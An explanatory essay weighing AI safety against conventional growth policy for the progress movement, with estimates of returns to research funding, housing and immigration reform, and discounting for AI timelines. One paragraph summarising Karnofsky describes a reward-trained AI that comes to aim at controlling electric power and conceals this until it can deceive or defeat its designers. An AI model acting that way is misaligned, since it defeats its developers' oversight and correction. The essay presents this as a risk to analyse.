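# AI Safety or Conventional Growth Policy: What Should the Progress Movement Prioritise?

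## What is the choice, and who has to make it?

The progress movement is a loose network of writers, think tanks and funders who want science, technology and the economy to advance faster. Its intellectual side is called progress studies, which dates from July 2019, when the economist Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, published *We Need a New Science of Progress* in *The Atlantic*. By progress they meant the economic, technological, scientific, cultural and organisational advances that have raised living standards over the past couple of centuries. They complained that existing scholarship on progress was scattered. Someone who wanted to know how to find and train talented students, for example, would have to draw on psychometrics, sociology, economics and several other fields.

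Institutions followed quickly. The online magazine *Works in Progress* started in 2020, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, in January 2022, and the Progress Forum, a discussion site, that April. The movement is politically mixed. *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!*, an exchange between Clara Collier, the editor of *Asterisk* magazine, and Jason Crawford, the founder of the Roots of Progress Institute, describes a movement that includes libertarian-leaning advocates of growth, "supply-side progressives" on the left and believers in "American dynamism" on the right. It also includes campaigners for more housing, people who want to reform how science is funded and carried out (metascience), and ecomodernists, who look to technology and growth to solve environmental problems. It overlaps with the abundance movement, a mainly American political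 movement for more building and more capable government.

### The diagnosis and the remedies

Much of the movement's urgency comes from the belief that growth in rich countries slowed around 1970 and never fully recovered. Cowen argued in his 2011 book *The Great Stagnation* that the United States had reached a technological plateau, and Jon Baskin, who interviewed him for *The Point*, presents progress studies as Cowen's response. Crawford, more cautiously, told The Hub, a Canadian outlet, that progress has slowed but not stopped. He said it is still faster than at any time before the Industrial Revolution, but slower than it was from the late 19th century to the middle of the 20th. He says he was sceptical at first that progress had slowed, but changed his mind.

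Official figures support much of the stagnation story. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Changes in nonfarm business productivity, 1947-2008* (2009) shows that growth in output per hour slowed from the early 1970s to 1995, then recovered. But growth has picked up again recently. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports, from the Bureau's latest release, that output per hour has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) puts the current trend at 2.5%. If that lasts, it would rival the strong growth of 1997 to 2005, though nothing in recent decades has matched the long run of very strong growth from the mid-1940s to the mid-1960s.

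It is less clear whether better technology explains the improvement. Economists usually look for technology's contribution in total factor productivity, the growth in output left after accounting for extra labour and equipment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) estimates that it grew by 1.0% a year from 2019 to 2025, up from 0.6% in the previous business cycle. Yet the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* series, once adjusted for how hard firms are working their staff and machines, fell by 0.42% over the year to mid-2026. The bank's economists also warn, in *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?*, that a lasting surge usually becomes obvious only in hindsight. Progress advocates can still say that growth is slower than it was in 1960, but they would be wrong to say that it is stuck where it was in 2015.

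The movement's usual remedies have little to do with AI. They include letting cities build more housing, spending more on research and spending it better, admitting more immigrants (especially skilled ones), and repealing regulations that stop people from building, particularly in energy. Conventional growth policy is a convenient name for them, since the case for each would hold even if AI never became very important.

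### What AI adds to the question

The choice is complicated because AI might have very large effects. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, for instance by automating research. People who work on the subject call their estimates of when it will arrive "timelines". An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A war that killed a hundred million people would be horrific, but not necessarily an existential catastrophe, because the survivors could recover.

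AI safety work is research, policy and advocacy meant to prevent catastrophic misuse of advanced AI, such as designing a pathogen, or loss of human control over it. Alignment, one branch of this work, tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Collier's examples of the day-to-day work include designing better tests of whether a model is dangerous and finding ways to get useful labour out of a model that may be. Policy work ranges from company commitments on testing to proposals for government licensing, and people who agree on the commitments can disagree sharply about licensing.

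By late 2026, AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its Claude models had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

### Whitaker's irony

Nick Whitaker, one of the founders of *Works in Progress*, put the dilemma to others in the progress movement in *PASTA and Progress*, a short essay published on the Progress Forum on 7 June 2022 (Whitaker, 2022). He begins by endorsing the standard reforms, then lists the obstacles they face. Western governments look sclerotic, so change is hard to enact. Population growth is collapsing in the United States, and in most economic models of growth, people are the source of new ideas. Ideas are also probably getting harder to find, as researchers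 use up the easy ones.

Whitaker wondered whether a successful progress movement might lift American economic growth to 2.5% a year, or to 4%. He noted that growth had averaged 2.7% a year since the Reagan administration, but less than 2% over the latest ten years. He posed his figures as questions and offered no model for them, but they give a useful sense of scale. Growth has barely changed since then. In *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, Li (2026) reports growth of 2.1% over the year to mid-2026 and a trend of 2%.

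An economy growing at 2% a year doubles in 35 years. At 2.5% it doubles in 28, and at 4% in about 18. After 25 years, an economy growing at 2.5% would be 13% larger than one growing at 2%, and one growing at 4% would be 62% larger. If immigration contributed to the faster growth, some of the gain would come from having more people, so the gain per person would be smaller. These gains are very large by the standards of ordinary politics. There may be good reason to doubt that 4% is achievable, since legislatures can fail to change even a zoning code.

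Whitaker then compares the reforms with PASTA, a form of AI whose effects could be much larger. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell who was then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed the idea and coined the name in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021). It stands for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement" and means an AI system, or a collection of them, that can do essentially everything people now do to advance science and technology. Karnofsky chose the concept partly to avoid arguments about "artificial general intelligence", since something narrower would be enough to change the world.

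The mechanism is a feedback loop. New ideas make it possible to support more minds, and more minds have more ideas. The human population no longer grows in response to new ideas, so people remain the bottleneck in research even though computers speed it up. PASTA would remove the bottleneck, because it could research how to make more and better PASTA. Copies could run in parallel and at different speeds. Karnofsky thinks progress could become explosive even if the systems are no cleverer than people, as long as they are as good as people at making more of these systems.

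The same systems could be dangerous because of how developers make them. Developers train a modern AI by trial and error, rewarding results, and end up with a vast set of numbers that nobody can read like a program. Karnofsky gives the example of a system that is rewarded whenever its actions happen to bring more electric power under its control, since advancing technology often does that. The system might come to aim at electric power itself. Its designers would see good results throughout training and might not notice this aim until the system was powerful enough to deceive or defeat them. Even without such a failure, people could use the technology that PASTA produced to build devastating weapons.

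Whitaker writes that progress advocates are "caught in a funny place". Their near-term goals look good but not world-changing, and the big bet "may be a suicide ...". He suggests that the implication "might simply be to work in AI alignment and policy", and that his colleagues should at least be more curious about the subject. The irony of the title is that effective altruists, though gloomy about AI, take seriously a far grander future than anything on the progress movement's agenda.

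Whitaker marked the essay "Epistemic status: low", and it should be read that way. Its weakest part is the defence of PASTA's plausibility. He says that nobody has made a devastating argument against it and points to the text and image generators of 2022, but plenty of forecasts that nobody refuted have still failed. AI's record in research by late 2026 supports his case far better than the evidence he had, but it doesn't remove a doubt that Karnofsky himself raised in October 2021. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky asked what would happen if AI could automate 99% of research and no more. The tasks left to people might then limit the pace of everything else, and growth might speed up a good deal without exploding.

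The bigger gap is in the last step of the argument. Even if a technology is enormous and dangerous, one more person working on its safety might not make it less dangerous. Whitaker's essay doesn't address this.

He had gone further in a longer piece, written in late 2021 on a grant from the Long Term Future Fund, which supports work on existential risk. In *The Crux*, Whitaker (2021) asks how likely artificial general intelligence is within a century and how likely alignment is to succeed. If both are likely, AI will bring the growth and the progress enthusiast "might as well kick back and relax". If the AI is likely but alignment isn't, safety should come before everything. A movement for raising the growth rate really makes sense only if the AI is far off, and even then Whitaker sees no reason to take resources away from safety. He concludes that a person willing to work on either should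 work on safety. But he ends the essay leaning towards a different view, that the worst risks are ones nobody has thought of yet, so safety work done in advance is bound to be misplaced and it is better to build institutions that can react fast.

### Steering and speed

*The Crux* takes its title from a question Crawford asked effective altruists in June 2021. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to work out where money and effort do the most good. Many of its members are longtermists, who think improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority and therefore worry most about extinction.

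Crawford compared humanity to people in a car on the highway of progress. Everyone in the discussion agrees that the trip is good and that faster is better as long as the car doesn't crash. The people worried about existential risk think the car is out of control, so they want better steering before anyone accelerates, and might even slow down. The people in the progress movement think the car is already losing speed and want to focus on accelerating, with better steering as a secondary goal.

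Crawford also put other passengers in the car, who are shouting for it to slow down or turn round, and a few of them are lunging for the wheel. He complained that effective altruists never seemed to discuss these people, whereas he saw persuading the public that forward is a good direction as a large part of the job.

A few days earlier, Max Daniel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had made a similar comparison from the longtermist side in *Progress studies vs. longtermist EA* (2021). In his view, the two communities agree about most of the past. Both regard the Industrial Revolution as a huge and underrated improvement in human life, though a longtermist listing the most consequential events in history would add the Manhattan Project and the hydrogen bomb, which first gave people the means to destroy themselves. Progress advocates fear that growth will peter out, while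 longtermists fear that people will mismanage it. Daniel grants that permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe, but longtermists tend to worry more about engineered pandemics and misaligned AI, so they favour speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

Crawford called this a good characterisation, so it isn't merely one camp's caricature of the other. Daniel adds in an aside that longtermists tend to expect progress to accelerate anyway, mainly because of AI. People who expect that have little reason to work on speeding it up, so a good deal of what looks like a clash of temperaments may be a disagreement about how fast progress will be without their help. Crawford made much the same point in his exchange with Collier, saying that effective altruists see progress as close to inevitable while his own side sees it as fragile. The longtermists' expectation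 has held up well for AI itself since 2021, but it isn't yet clear from the productivity figures whether it holds for the economy as a whole.

The metaphor is misleading in one way, because a car has only one accelerator. Collier objected that society can choose to prioritise vaccines over tools for making bioweapons. Crawford agreed that society doesn't have to speed up or slow down all technologies together, but doubted that anyone knows in advance which ones will be protective and which dangerous.

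### Whose decision

No one person directs the progress movement. The question "Should it prioritise AI safety?" combines decisions that belong to different people, and an argument that works for one decision can fail for another.

Coefficient Giving, which until recently called itself Open Philanthropy, funds both kinds of work. Its Abundance and Growth Fund, launched in 2025 with Collison among the donors, is to spend $120 million over three years, and is one of 13 funds listed in *Coefficient Giving*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki. Berger and Oehlsen, in *Why We Fund Both Progress and Safety*, defend the combination partly on the ground that safety is itself a kind of progress. A simpler reason for a large funder to support both is that the best grants in any field go first, so each further million does less good. The funder should keep moving money to whichever field does more with the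 next dollar until the two are level, and with a large enough budget it will nearly always end up funding both. The fact that Coefficient Giving does so is therefore very little evidence about which cause matters more. A donor with $500 gives too little to use up the best opportunities in either field, so if her only aim is to do the most good, she should give all of it to the better cause.

The funder's staff have described in the Stanford Social Innovation Review how its early funding for housing reform and AI succeeded. In 2019 the funder backed the programme that became ML Alignment and Theory Scholars (MATS), which has since trained hundreds of people, over 80% of whom went on to work in AI safety and security. That is good evidence that funding can produce safety researchers, but it is harder to find out how much those researchers reduce risk.

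An advocacy group such as the Institute for Progress has less freedom to mix the two priorities. Its assets are its expertise, its reputation and the allies who will turn up for a vote, and it can't move these between issues the way a funder moves money. A group that has spent years learning environmental permitting law doesn't become credible on AI by hiring one analyst. It may also lose supporters by taking up AI. Crawford supports testing AI models before release and monitoring them afterwards, but he opposes licences for training runs and a new agency with power to approve models. A pro-growth organisation that came out for licensing would be opposing part of its own base. Whitaker isn't satisfied with the defence that the movement has no comparative advantage in talking about AI. He argues that if AI will decide the long-run growth rate, people who care about that rate have to discuss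 it. That seems right, but it only supports having informed views on AI, which a group can have without giving up its housing campaign.

Individuals choosing a job also face this choice. A career is hard to split, so balancing a portfolio as a funder would is of little use, and personal fit matters much more. Suppose an economist would get twice as much done on zoning as on AI policy. She should switch to AI policy only if a given amount of progress there is worth more than twice as much as the same amount on zoning. Whitaker's rule about the person willing to work on either implicitly assumes that she would be about equally good at both. Many people in the progress movement wouldn't be, though a young generalist might.

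Whitaker's 2022 essay does not distinguish between these cases. Whitaker closes by asking whether it would be silly if "we were working on NSF spending when the takeoff began" (the NSF is the National Science Foundation, an American research funder). The answer might be yes for one talented 25-year-old even when a think tank is right to keep its science-funding team.

### What the answer depends on

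All of these people need estimates of the same few quantities, and a rough formula shows how they fit together. For one more unit of effort (a year's work or a grant):

value of growth work ≈ B × T − C × L

value of safety work ≈ R × F × L

B is the expected yearly benefit of the extra growth work, after allowing for the chance that the campaign fails. T is the number of years for which that benefit matters. L is the loss from an AI catastrophe, R is the probability of one, and F is the fraction of that probability that the extra safety work removes. C is the change, positive or negative, that the growth work itself makes to the probability of catastrophe.

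The headwinds on Whitaker's list all affect B, as does the difference between his 2.5% and his 4%. Timelines affect T. Fifty years of growth at 4% instead of 2% would make the economy more than two and a half times as large as it would otherwise have been. Five years would make it only 10% larger, and few reforms show their full effect within five years of an advocate starting work on them. But some reforms might be worth more in a world with powerful AI, in which case B would rise as T fell.

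R gets most of the public attention, and some people refuse to estimate it. Crawford says that the progress community tends to reject such probabilities where there are too many unknowns. Collier also criticises the numbers in circulation, but she replies that the risk is not unknowable, since the arguments for it start from existing technologies and concern only the next few years or decades. R is useful only when multiplied by F, so a person who puts the risk at 20% but thinks that extra safety work achieves nothing should act like a person who puts the risk at zero.

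People disagree even about whether C is positive or negative. Faster growth could bring dangerous technologies sooner, or it could pay for defences against them and shorten the time people spend exposed. If C is positive and L is very large, a successful growth campaign might do net harm, but if C is negative, the same campaign is a form of safety work. Whitaker reviewed the debate in 2021, found a lot of uncertainty about this on both sides, and thought research on it had barely begun.

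## What do research funding and other growth policies achieve?

Of the movement's remedies, research funding has the most explicit estimates behind it, so it is a good place to start estimating B, the yearly benefit of extra growth work. The case for public money is that ideas are what economists call public goods, which markets tend to supply too little of. Once someone has discovered that penicillin treats infections, every doctor in the world can use the discovery without using it up. But a company decides how much research to do by looking at its own profits, and much of the value of a good idea goes to other people.

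Some of the benefit of an innovation goes to competitors who copy the idea, some to customers who would have paid more than the price, and some to later researchers who build on it. The benefit to later researchers is the hardest to trace. Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, give the example of general relativity, which turned out to be essential to satellite navigation and therefore to Uber. No company would have funded Einstein's work in the hope of earning money from taxi rides. The Dallas Fed likewise says that the private sector neglects basic research because the results are hard to turn into money. National borders make the problem worse. Berger and Oehlsen argue that rich countries spent too little on mRNA vaccines even for their own purposes, and far too little once the benefits to poor countries are counted.

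Private research can also be worth less to society than to the firm that does it. A firm may profit greatly from a small improvement by taking its rivals' customers, and several laboratories may race each other to the same result. Showing that a country does too little research therefore takes measurement as well as theory.

### The Jones–Summers calculation

Jones and Summers avoid tracing individual spillovers. They imagine that a country stops innovating for one year and then resumes exactly the same projects. It saves a year's spending on research and development (R&D), but it reaches every later level of productivity a year late, so it is poorer by one year's growth from then on. Comparing the loss with the saving gives the average social return, meaning the total benefit to society from a dollar of R&D:

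benefit per dollar = (g ÷ r) ÷ (x ÷ y)

Here g is the yearly growth of income per person, x ÷ y is the share of national income spent on R&D, and r is the discount rate, which reduces the value of benefits for each year they are delayed. The calculation for the United States uses growth of 1.8%, an R&D share of 2.7% and a discount rate of 5%. A permanent gain of 1.8% is then worth 36% of one year's income today (1.8 ÷ 5), and it costs 2.7% of one year's income. Dividing 36% by 2.7% gives $13.3 of benefit per dollar, which Berger and Oehlsen quote as about $14.

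The method has the advantage of including the costs of failed and duplicated projects and excluding profits that one firm takes from another, which don't raise national income. But it assumes that R&D causes all growth in income per person, and that the benefits arrive immediately and require no other investment. Jones and Summers relax these assumptions one at a time.

| Assumption | Benefit per dollar of R&D |
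|---|---|
| Immediate benefits, no other investment | $13.3 |
| Benefits after 6.5 years | $9.6 |
| Benefits after 20 years | $4.9 |
| R&D gets no credit for growth that comes from workers having more equipment | $8.9 |
| Net private investment counts as part of the cost of using new ideas | $5.3 |
| All extra capital per person counts as part of that cost | $4.0 |

The corrections can also apply together. A 20-year wait and the mildest of the capital corrections reduce the return to about $3.3 per dollar spent. If half of all productivity growth came without any spending, from workers getting better at their jobs with practice, the return would drop to about $1.6, which is still more than the dollar spent but far below $13. The return also depends heavily on the discount rate. With immediate benefits, it is $66.7 at a rate of 1% and $9.5 at 7%.

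Other omissions make the baseline too low. Official statistics tend to miss improvements in the quality of goods, GDP does not count longer lives, and other countries benefit from American research. Counting these benefits can raise the return above $20. Jones and Summers conservatively estimate the return at about $5, which seems safer for a campaigner to use than $14.

These figures are average returns on the research a country already does, but the value of a campaign for more funding depends on what the next dollar returns. If additional researchers mostly duplicate one another's work, the next dollar returns less than the average one. Jones and Summers calculate that it would return between $3.7 and $11.4, before correcting for lags or capital. The lowest figure applies if returns to extra research effort diminish fastest.

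### Counting the rest of the world

Tom Davidson and Matt Clancy produced larger estimates while working for Coefficient Giving. They count benefits to people everywhere and measure welfare instead of dollars. *Social Returns to Productivity Growth* (Davidson 2022) assumes that a 10% raise does a person the same amount of good at any income. Its unit is the good done by giving one dollar to someone earning $50,000 a year. Estimates in this unit can't be compared with the $13.3 figure, which counts a dollar of American income equally no matter who receives it.

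Davidson begins with a simplified case. The world spends about $2 trillion a year on R&D, so another $20 billion would raise the total by 1% for a year. If R&D normally makes productivity grow by 1% a year, it would grow by 1.01% in that year, and everyone would be 0.01% richer afterwards. Over 50 years, that gain for 8 billion people would do as much good as giving 400 million people a 10% raise for one year. Giving $50 each to 400 million people who live on $500 a year would also cost $20 billion and do the same amount of good.

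His full estimate is less favourable to research. He gives R&D credit for only 40% of productivity growth and assumes that poor countries will never get the full benefit of advances made in rich ones. On these assumptions, a dollar spent on R&D does 45 times as much good as his benchmark dollar, compared with 100 times for a dollar given to the very poor. Davidson (2022) says in a shorter summary, *Report on Social Returns to Productivity Growth*, that the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three in either direction.

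Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, uses the same unit and estimates the return to science at 60 to 70, before accounting for the risk that faster science might cause a catastrophe. He estimates that a year of science eventually raises incomes by 0.25%, and he also counts health benefits, which Davidson leaves out. Slightly more than half of Clancy's total comes from income, so on income alone the two estimates are not far apart. Clancy and Davidson use the same welfare formula and share an employer, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. A simpler version of Clancy's model gave a return of more than 300. He preferred the lower figure partly because, in the simpler version, tiny differences in population growth compound for centuries.

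### What happened when the government spent more

Campaigns for science are mostly about government funding, which these calculations combine with corporate R&D. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, studied government funding separately, using the postwar research budgets of the Defense and Energy departments, NASA, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the National Science Foundation and their predecessors. A government may change its research budget because the economy is doing badly, so such a study could mistake the effect of a recession for the effect of research. To avoid this, according to Clancy's *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*, Fieldhouse and Mertens identified 218 large budget changes, read documents from the time to find the reasons for each, and excluded those that policymakers had made in response to economic conditions.

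When nondefence research spending increases, productivity rises slowly, and the effect is clearest after 8 to 15 years. Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate that a 1% increase in the government's R&D capital (the accumulated value of past research, minus what has become outdated) eventually raises business productivity by about 0.2%. Some of this gain comes from schools, roads and other infrastructure that state and local governments later build. The direct effect of the research is about 0.11%.

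They estimate the return on nondefence R&D at 140 to 210%, meaning that an extra dollar of this capital eventually yields $1.40 to $2.10 of additional output each year. These figures ignore the delay before any benefits, so they are not interest rates. Jones and Summers's baseline return, stated in the same way, is 67%, but it falls to 11% if the benefits take 20 years to arrive.

The estimates of 67% and 140% or more can both be right, because Jones and Summers average over every kind of R&D. *May 2025 Updates* (Clancy, 2025) goes through a reconciliation that Fieldhouse and Mertens proposed. Private research has made up 54% of the postwar total, defence research 26% and other government research 20%. If the returns are 55%, 25% and 175% respectively, the average is 71%, close to Jones and Summers' 67%. The figure for defence is little better than a guess, since Fieldhouse and Mertens found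 no clear effect of defence research within 15 years. Secrecy may limit its benefits, or they may take longer to appear.

A more serious worry is that most of the extra nondefence money in the study went to NASA, with the NIH second. Clancy points out that Sputnik may have shown Congress that space research was about to pay off, in which case the results would overstate the returns to research in general. Fieldhouse and Mertens try to account for this using the share prices of innovative industries. Arnaud Dyèvre, whose work Clancy also describes, used patents to match firms to government research in their own fields, and found that a 1% rise in government R&D raised firms' productivity by about 0.024% within five years. This is encouraging because his method doesn't depend on interpreting old budget documents.

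Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate that slower growth in public capital, meaning research and infrastructure together, explains about 0.4 percentage points of the great stagnation, a slowdown in productivity growth of roughly one point after the 1960s. Clancy notes that US federal support for basic and applied research has stayed near $0.38 per $100 of GDP since the 1970s. But spending on development, such as building rockets, fell sharply from the $1.50 per $100 it had reached at the height of the space race.

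### How long it takes

Companies usually get a product to market within five years of doing the research, but university research takes much longer. Jones and Summers put the usual lag from basic research to productivity at about 20 years, as does Clancy. Jones and Summers' average lag for all American R&D is 6.5 years because development accounts for 63% of it and basic research for only 17%. A movement that campaigns for university science should expect a lag much closer to 20 years.

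The rest of the world waits longer. Global life expectancy in 2019 was 72.8 years, a level Americans had reached in 1976. From comparisons like this, Clancy estimates that new technology takes another 54 years to reach the average person, for a total lag of 74 years. Technology spreads gradually, so some people benefit much sooner than this average.

### Ideas are getting harder to find

For several decades, the number of researchers has grown much faster than their results. Davidson relies on a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who compared research effort with American productivity growth between 1930 and 2015. Their estimates imply that each time productivity doubles, raising it by another 1% takes about five times as much research effort. This happened even though researchers gained computers and the internet. Researchers may be using up the easy ideas, and they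 may also have to study for longer before they can contribute.

The gain from a single burst of funding therefore fades. Other researchers would have found some of the resulting ideas a few years later anyway, and now have to look for harder ones. In Davidson's model, the percentage gain in income shrinks towards zero, and most of the benefit comes within a century.

Research also has to keep expanding just to hold growth steady. For productivity to keep growing by 1% a year, research effort must grow by well over 2% a year. A one-time increase in the science budget, even if permanent, would therefore speed up growth only for a while. It would leave the country richer than it would otherwise have been, but growing no faster.

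Research funding can still be worthwhile. The richer economy is worth having, and Jones and Summers's estimates of the return on an additional dollar already allow for diminishing returns. Davidson suspects that the returns to research were much higher in the past, when far fewer people did it. If so, earlier governments should have spent more, but that hardly justifies spending less now.

### What half a point of growth is worth

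If reforms raised growth from 2% to 2.5% a year and kept it there, income would be about 5% higher after ten years, and about 28% higher after fifty, than it would have been without them. Only about 2% of the extra income over those fifty years would come in the first decade, and more than four-fifths would come in the last twenty-five years.

Research lags delay the gains further. If the reforms pass today but growth doesn't speed up for 15 years, income is no higher after ten years and about 19% higher after fifty. Someone who expects AI to remake the economy within a couple of decades will want to discount such late gains, though people dispute by how much.

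An extra half point of growth would also be hard to achieve through research funding alone. By Fieldhouse and Mertens's estimates, raising productivity by 5% would take 25% to 45% more government R&D capital than there would otherwise have been, assuming that large changes have proportionally the same effect as small ones. Sustaining the extra half point would require repeating this increase every decade.

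Even the 2% is not guaranteed. Clancy cites the economist Chad Jones, who attributes about half of American growth per person since the 1950s to changes that can't continue indefinitely, such as more years of schooling and a larger share of the population in work. If those changes run out, even a successful progress movement might spend decades just keeping growth from falling.

### Housing and skilled immigration

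Housing reform raises income by letting more people move to productive cities, where many would earn more and invent more. Restrictions on building now make those cities too expensive for them. Berger and Oehlsen explain that reform is politically difficult because existing residents vote against new homes and the people who would move into them can't yet vote there. The policy doesn't depend on new discoveries, so its benefits can start as soon as the homes are finished. But the gain from moving people to better jobs is largely one-time. Growth should then settle back towards the rate that new ideas allow, perhaps slightly higher if bigger cities produce more ideas. Berger and Oehlsen don't estimate the total gain, and it would be unwise to assume that zoning reform has the same returns as research. Lower rents and less homelessness would be worth having even if growth did not change.

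Skilled immigration is closer to research policy because it increases the supply of researchers. Davidson thinks campaigning for more skilled visas could speed up research more than funding it directly. The two policies also complement each other, because extra grants achieve less if there are few additional scientists to hire, and Jones and Summers name immigration as one way to find more. However, as Clancy told the 80,000 Hours podcast, a visa rule can select people by their qualifications but not by the projects they will work on.

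### From a good policy to a good campaign

Advocates spend money to change the chance that a government will adopt a policy, not to fund research or build houses directly, so the return on a campaign can be very different from the return on the policy itself.

Clancy gave 80,000 Hours an example with made-up numbers. Suppose that $1 billion a year spent on improving scientific institutions made the world's $360 billion of science 10% more effective. That would be like having another $36 billion of science. At $70 of social value per dollar, it would be worth about $2.5 trillion, or roughly 2,500 times the cost. But if the project had only a 1% chance of working, the expected return would fall to 25 times the cost, and the billion would do more good as ordinary research grants, which return 70 times their cost. The project beats the grants only if its chance of success is above about 3%.

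Davidson's estimate leads to a similar test. In 2022 his employer wanted its grants in global health and wellbeing to do at least 1,000 times as much good as the benchmark dollar. Ordinary research, at 45 times, fell far short. Advocacy could meet that bar if each dollar spent secured about $22 of research that would not otherwise have been funded. A $2 million campaign for $1 billion of research funding would therefore have to raise the chance of success by about 4.5 percentage points. Berger and Oehlsen judge that the best advocacy for science meets their bar, and it seems plausible that some campaigns have raised the odds by that much, though it is hard to know which.

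The movement can point to many recent wins. According to an article published in Breakthrough Journal after the November 2026 midterm elections, the ROAD to Housing Act was one of the few major bipartisan laws of the 119th Congress. When the article appeared, Congress was also close to passing the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which energy campaigners had sought for years. State legislatures had passed hundreds of housing and energy permitting bills in two years. New York City adopted "City of Yes", its largest zoning overhaul in 60 years, after campaigning by groups that Berger and Oehlsen's organisation had funded early on.

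The article puts philanthropic spending on abundance at tens of millions of dollars a year, compared with about $9 billion for the climate movement. If the campaigners deserve even a modest share of the credit for these laws, the money was very well spent. But the author helps to produce the movement's annual conference, and a count of bills doesn't show how many would have passed without the campaigners or how many homes will follow. The laws are evidence that legislatures can change zoning codes, but much weaker evidence that national growth will rise by half a point.

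Science advocates have had to put some of their effort into opposing cuts. In 2025 the President's budget proposed cutting the NIH by 40%, which led Clancy (2025) and three colleagues to investigate what would have happened if the agency had been that much smaller. Jones and Summers put the NIH's share of government-financed research at 20 to 25%, so the cut would remove 8 to 10% of that research. If it lasted long enough for the government's R&D capital to shrink in proportion, Fieldhouse and Mertens's estimates from past budgets imply that business productivity would end up roughly 1 to 2% lower. This assumes that NIH research is about as productive as other government-financed research and that cuts do as much harm as increases do good.

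By the same arithmetic, stopping the cut would be worth the same as raising growth from 2% to 2.5% for two to four years. But it would be hard to present as a success, because preventing a cut doesn't add to a list of bills passed. A cut would also save the Treasury money in the first year, while most of the damage would take a decade or more to show up in the productivity figures.

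## Does the arrival of powerful AI make growth policy pointless or more valuable?

University research takes about 20 years to raise productivity, so this year's grants should raise it in the mid-2040s. By then AI systems may be doing most of the world's research and may already have found whatever those grants would have led to. This is the worry behind Whitaker's question about working on NSF spending when the takeoff began, and it applies to any reform that takes a long time to work.

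### Discounting for timelines

Suppose that transformative AI has a constant yearly chance, h, of arriving, given that it hasn't already. The probability that a benefit starting in t years begins before transformative AI arrives is then e^(−ht), where e is about 2.718.

| Yearly chance of AI (h) | Even odds of AI by | Benefit starting in 3 years comes first | Benefit starting in 20 years comes first |
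|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2061 | 94% | 67% |
| 5% | 2040 | 86% | 37% |
| 10% | 2033 | 74% | 14% |

The discount reduces the value of university science much more than that of housing, because people can move into new homes within a few years of a zoning reform, while research takes much longer to produce benefits. If powerful AI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, the homes are more than five times as likely as the research to benefit people before it arrives.

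Many people are unsure of h. Someone who gives equal weight to 2% and 10% should average the two probabilities in the last column, which gives 40%. Using the average rate of 6% would give only 30%. Slow reforms get most of their value from futures in which AI comes late, and the average rate gives those futures too little weight.

The value of growth work in the rough formula also depends on T, the number of years for which the benefit matters. Over the next 50 years, research that pays off after 20 would normally yield 30 years of benefits. If the benefits stop when AI arrives, T falls to about 15 years at h = 2% and 1.3 years at h = 10%, so even a very good science campaign is worth little on the shorter timeline.

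### How much of the benefit survives

That calculation assumes that the benefit vanishes when AI arrives, but an apartment building doesn't disappear because a computer can do physics. Let k be the share of the yearly benefit that survives. Then:

T = years of benefit before AI + k × years of benefit after AI

For a benefit that starts in 20 years, again counting only the next 50:

| Share that survives (k) | T if h = 2% | T if h = 10% |
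|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.1 | 1.3 |
| 0.25 | 18.8 | 8.5 |
| 0.5 | 22.6 | 15.6 |
| 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 1.5 | 37.4 | 44.4 |

If the yearly chance of AI (h) is 10%, raising k from 0 to 0.5 increases the policy's value as much as cutting that chance to 2%. k matters about as much as timelines, but arguments about growth policy and AI usually focus on timelines, and few people estimate k. If k is above 1, a policy is worth more the sooner AI comes.

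k has to be an average over everything that might happen after AI arrives, including a catastrophe that leaves nobody to benefit. It also depends on what the policy does. On Davidson's assumption that a 10% raise does the same good at any income, a reform that keeps raising incomes by the same percentage keeps its full value however rich AI makes everyone. A reform that adds a fixed number of dollars doesn't.

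For a discovery that AI would soon have made anyway, k is close to zero. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* gives a reason to set it a little higher. Even a very incomplete research programme could direct future AI researchers to a promising line of work, so they wouldn't have to rely on their own judgement. But the essay is about alignment research, where leaving the choice of direction to the AI is itself dangerous. The argument is weaker for battery chemistry, because few people would mind if an AI chose the next compound to test.

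### Weak links

The opposite case starts from the tasks that AI does not speed up. A laboratory might take ten years to bring a drug to patients, three for discovery and seven for clinical trials. If AI made discovery instantaneous, each drug would still take seven years. The laboratory would work 43% faster, and any further gain would require shorter trials, however capable the AI became.

Better research funding that halved discovery time would have made the old process 18% faster, but it would not speed up the new one. A trial reform that saved two years would have made the old process 25% faster, and it would make the new one 40% faster. So k is zero for the research funding and 1.6 for the trial reform.

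Economists call the slow steps weak links. The main work on them is by Charles (Chad) Jones of Stanford, whom Clancy cites on the sources of American growth (he is not the Jones of Jones and Summers). In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) model a whole economy in which output depends on many tasks, all of them essential. The key number is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, even an infinite amount of some tasks leaves total output finite.

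If AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share a of the economy's costs, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by:

(1 ÷ (1 − a))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

In the drug laboratory case, σ is one half, so the exponent is 1. Discovery is 30% of the total, so the formula gives 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.43.

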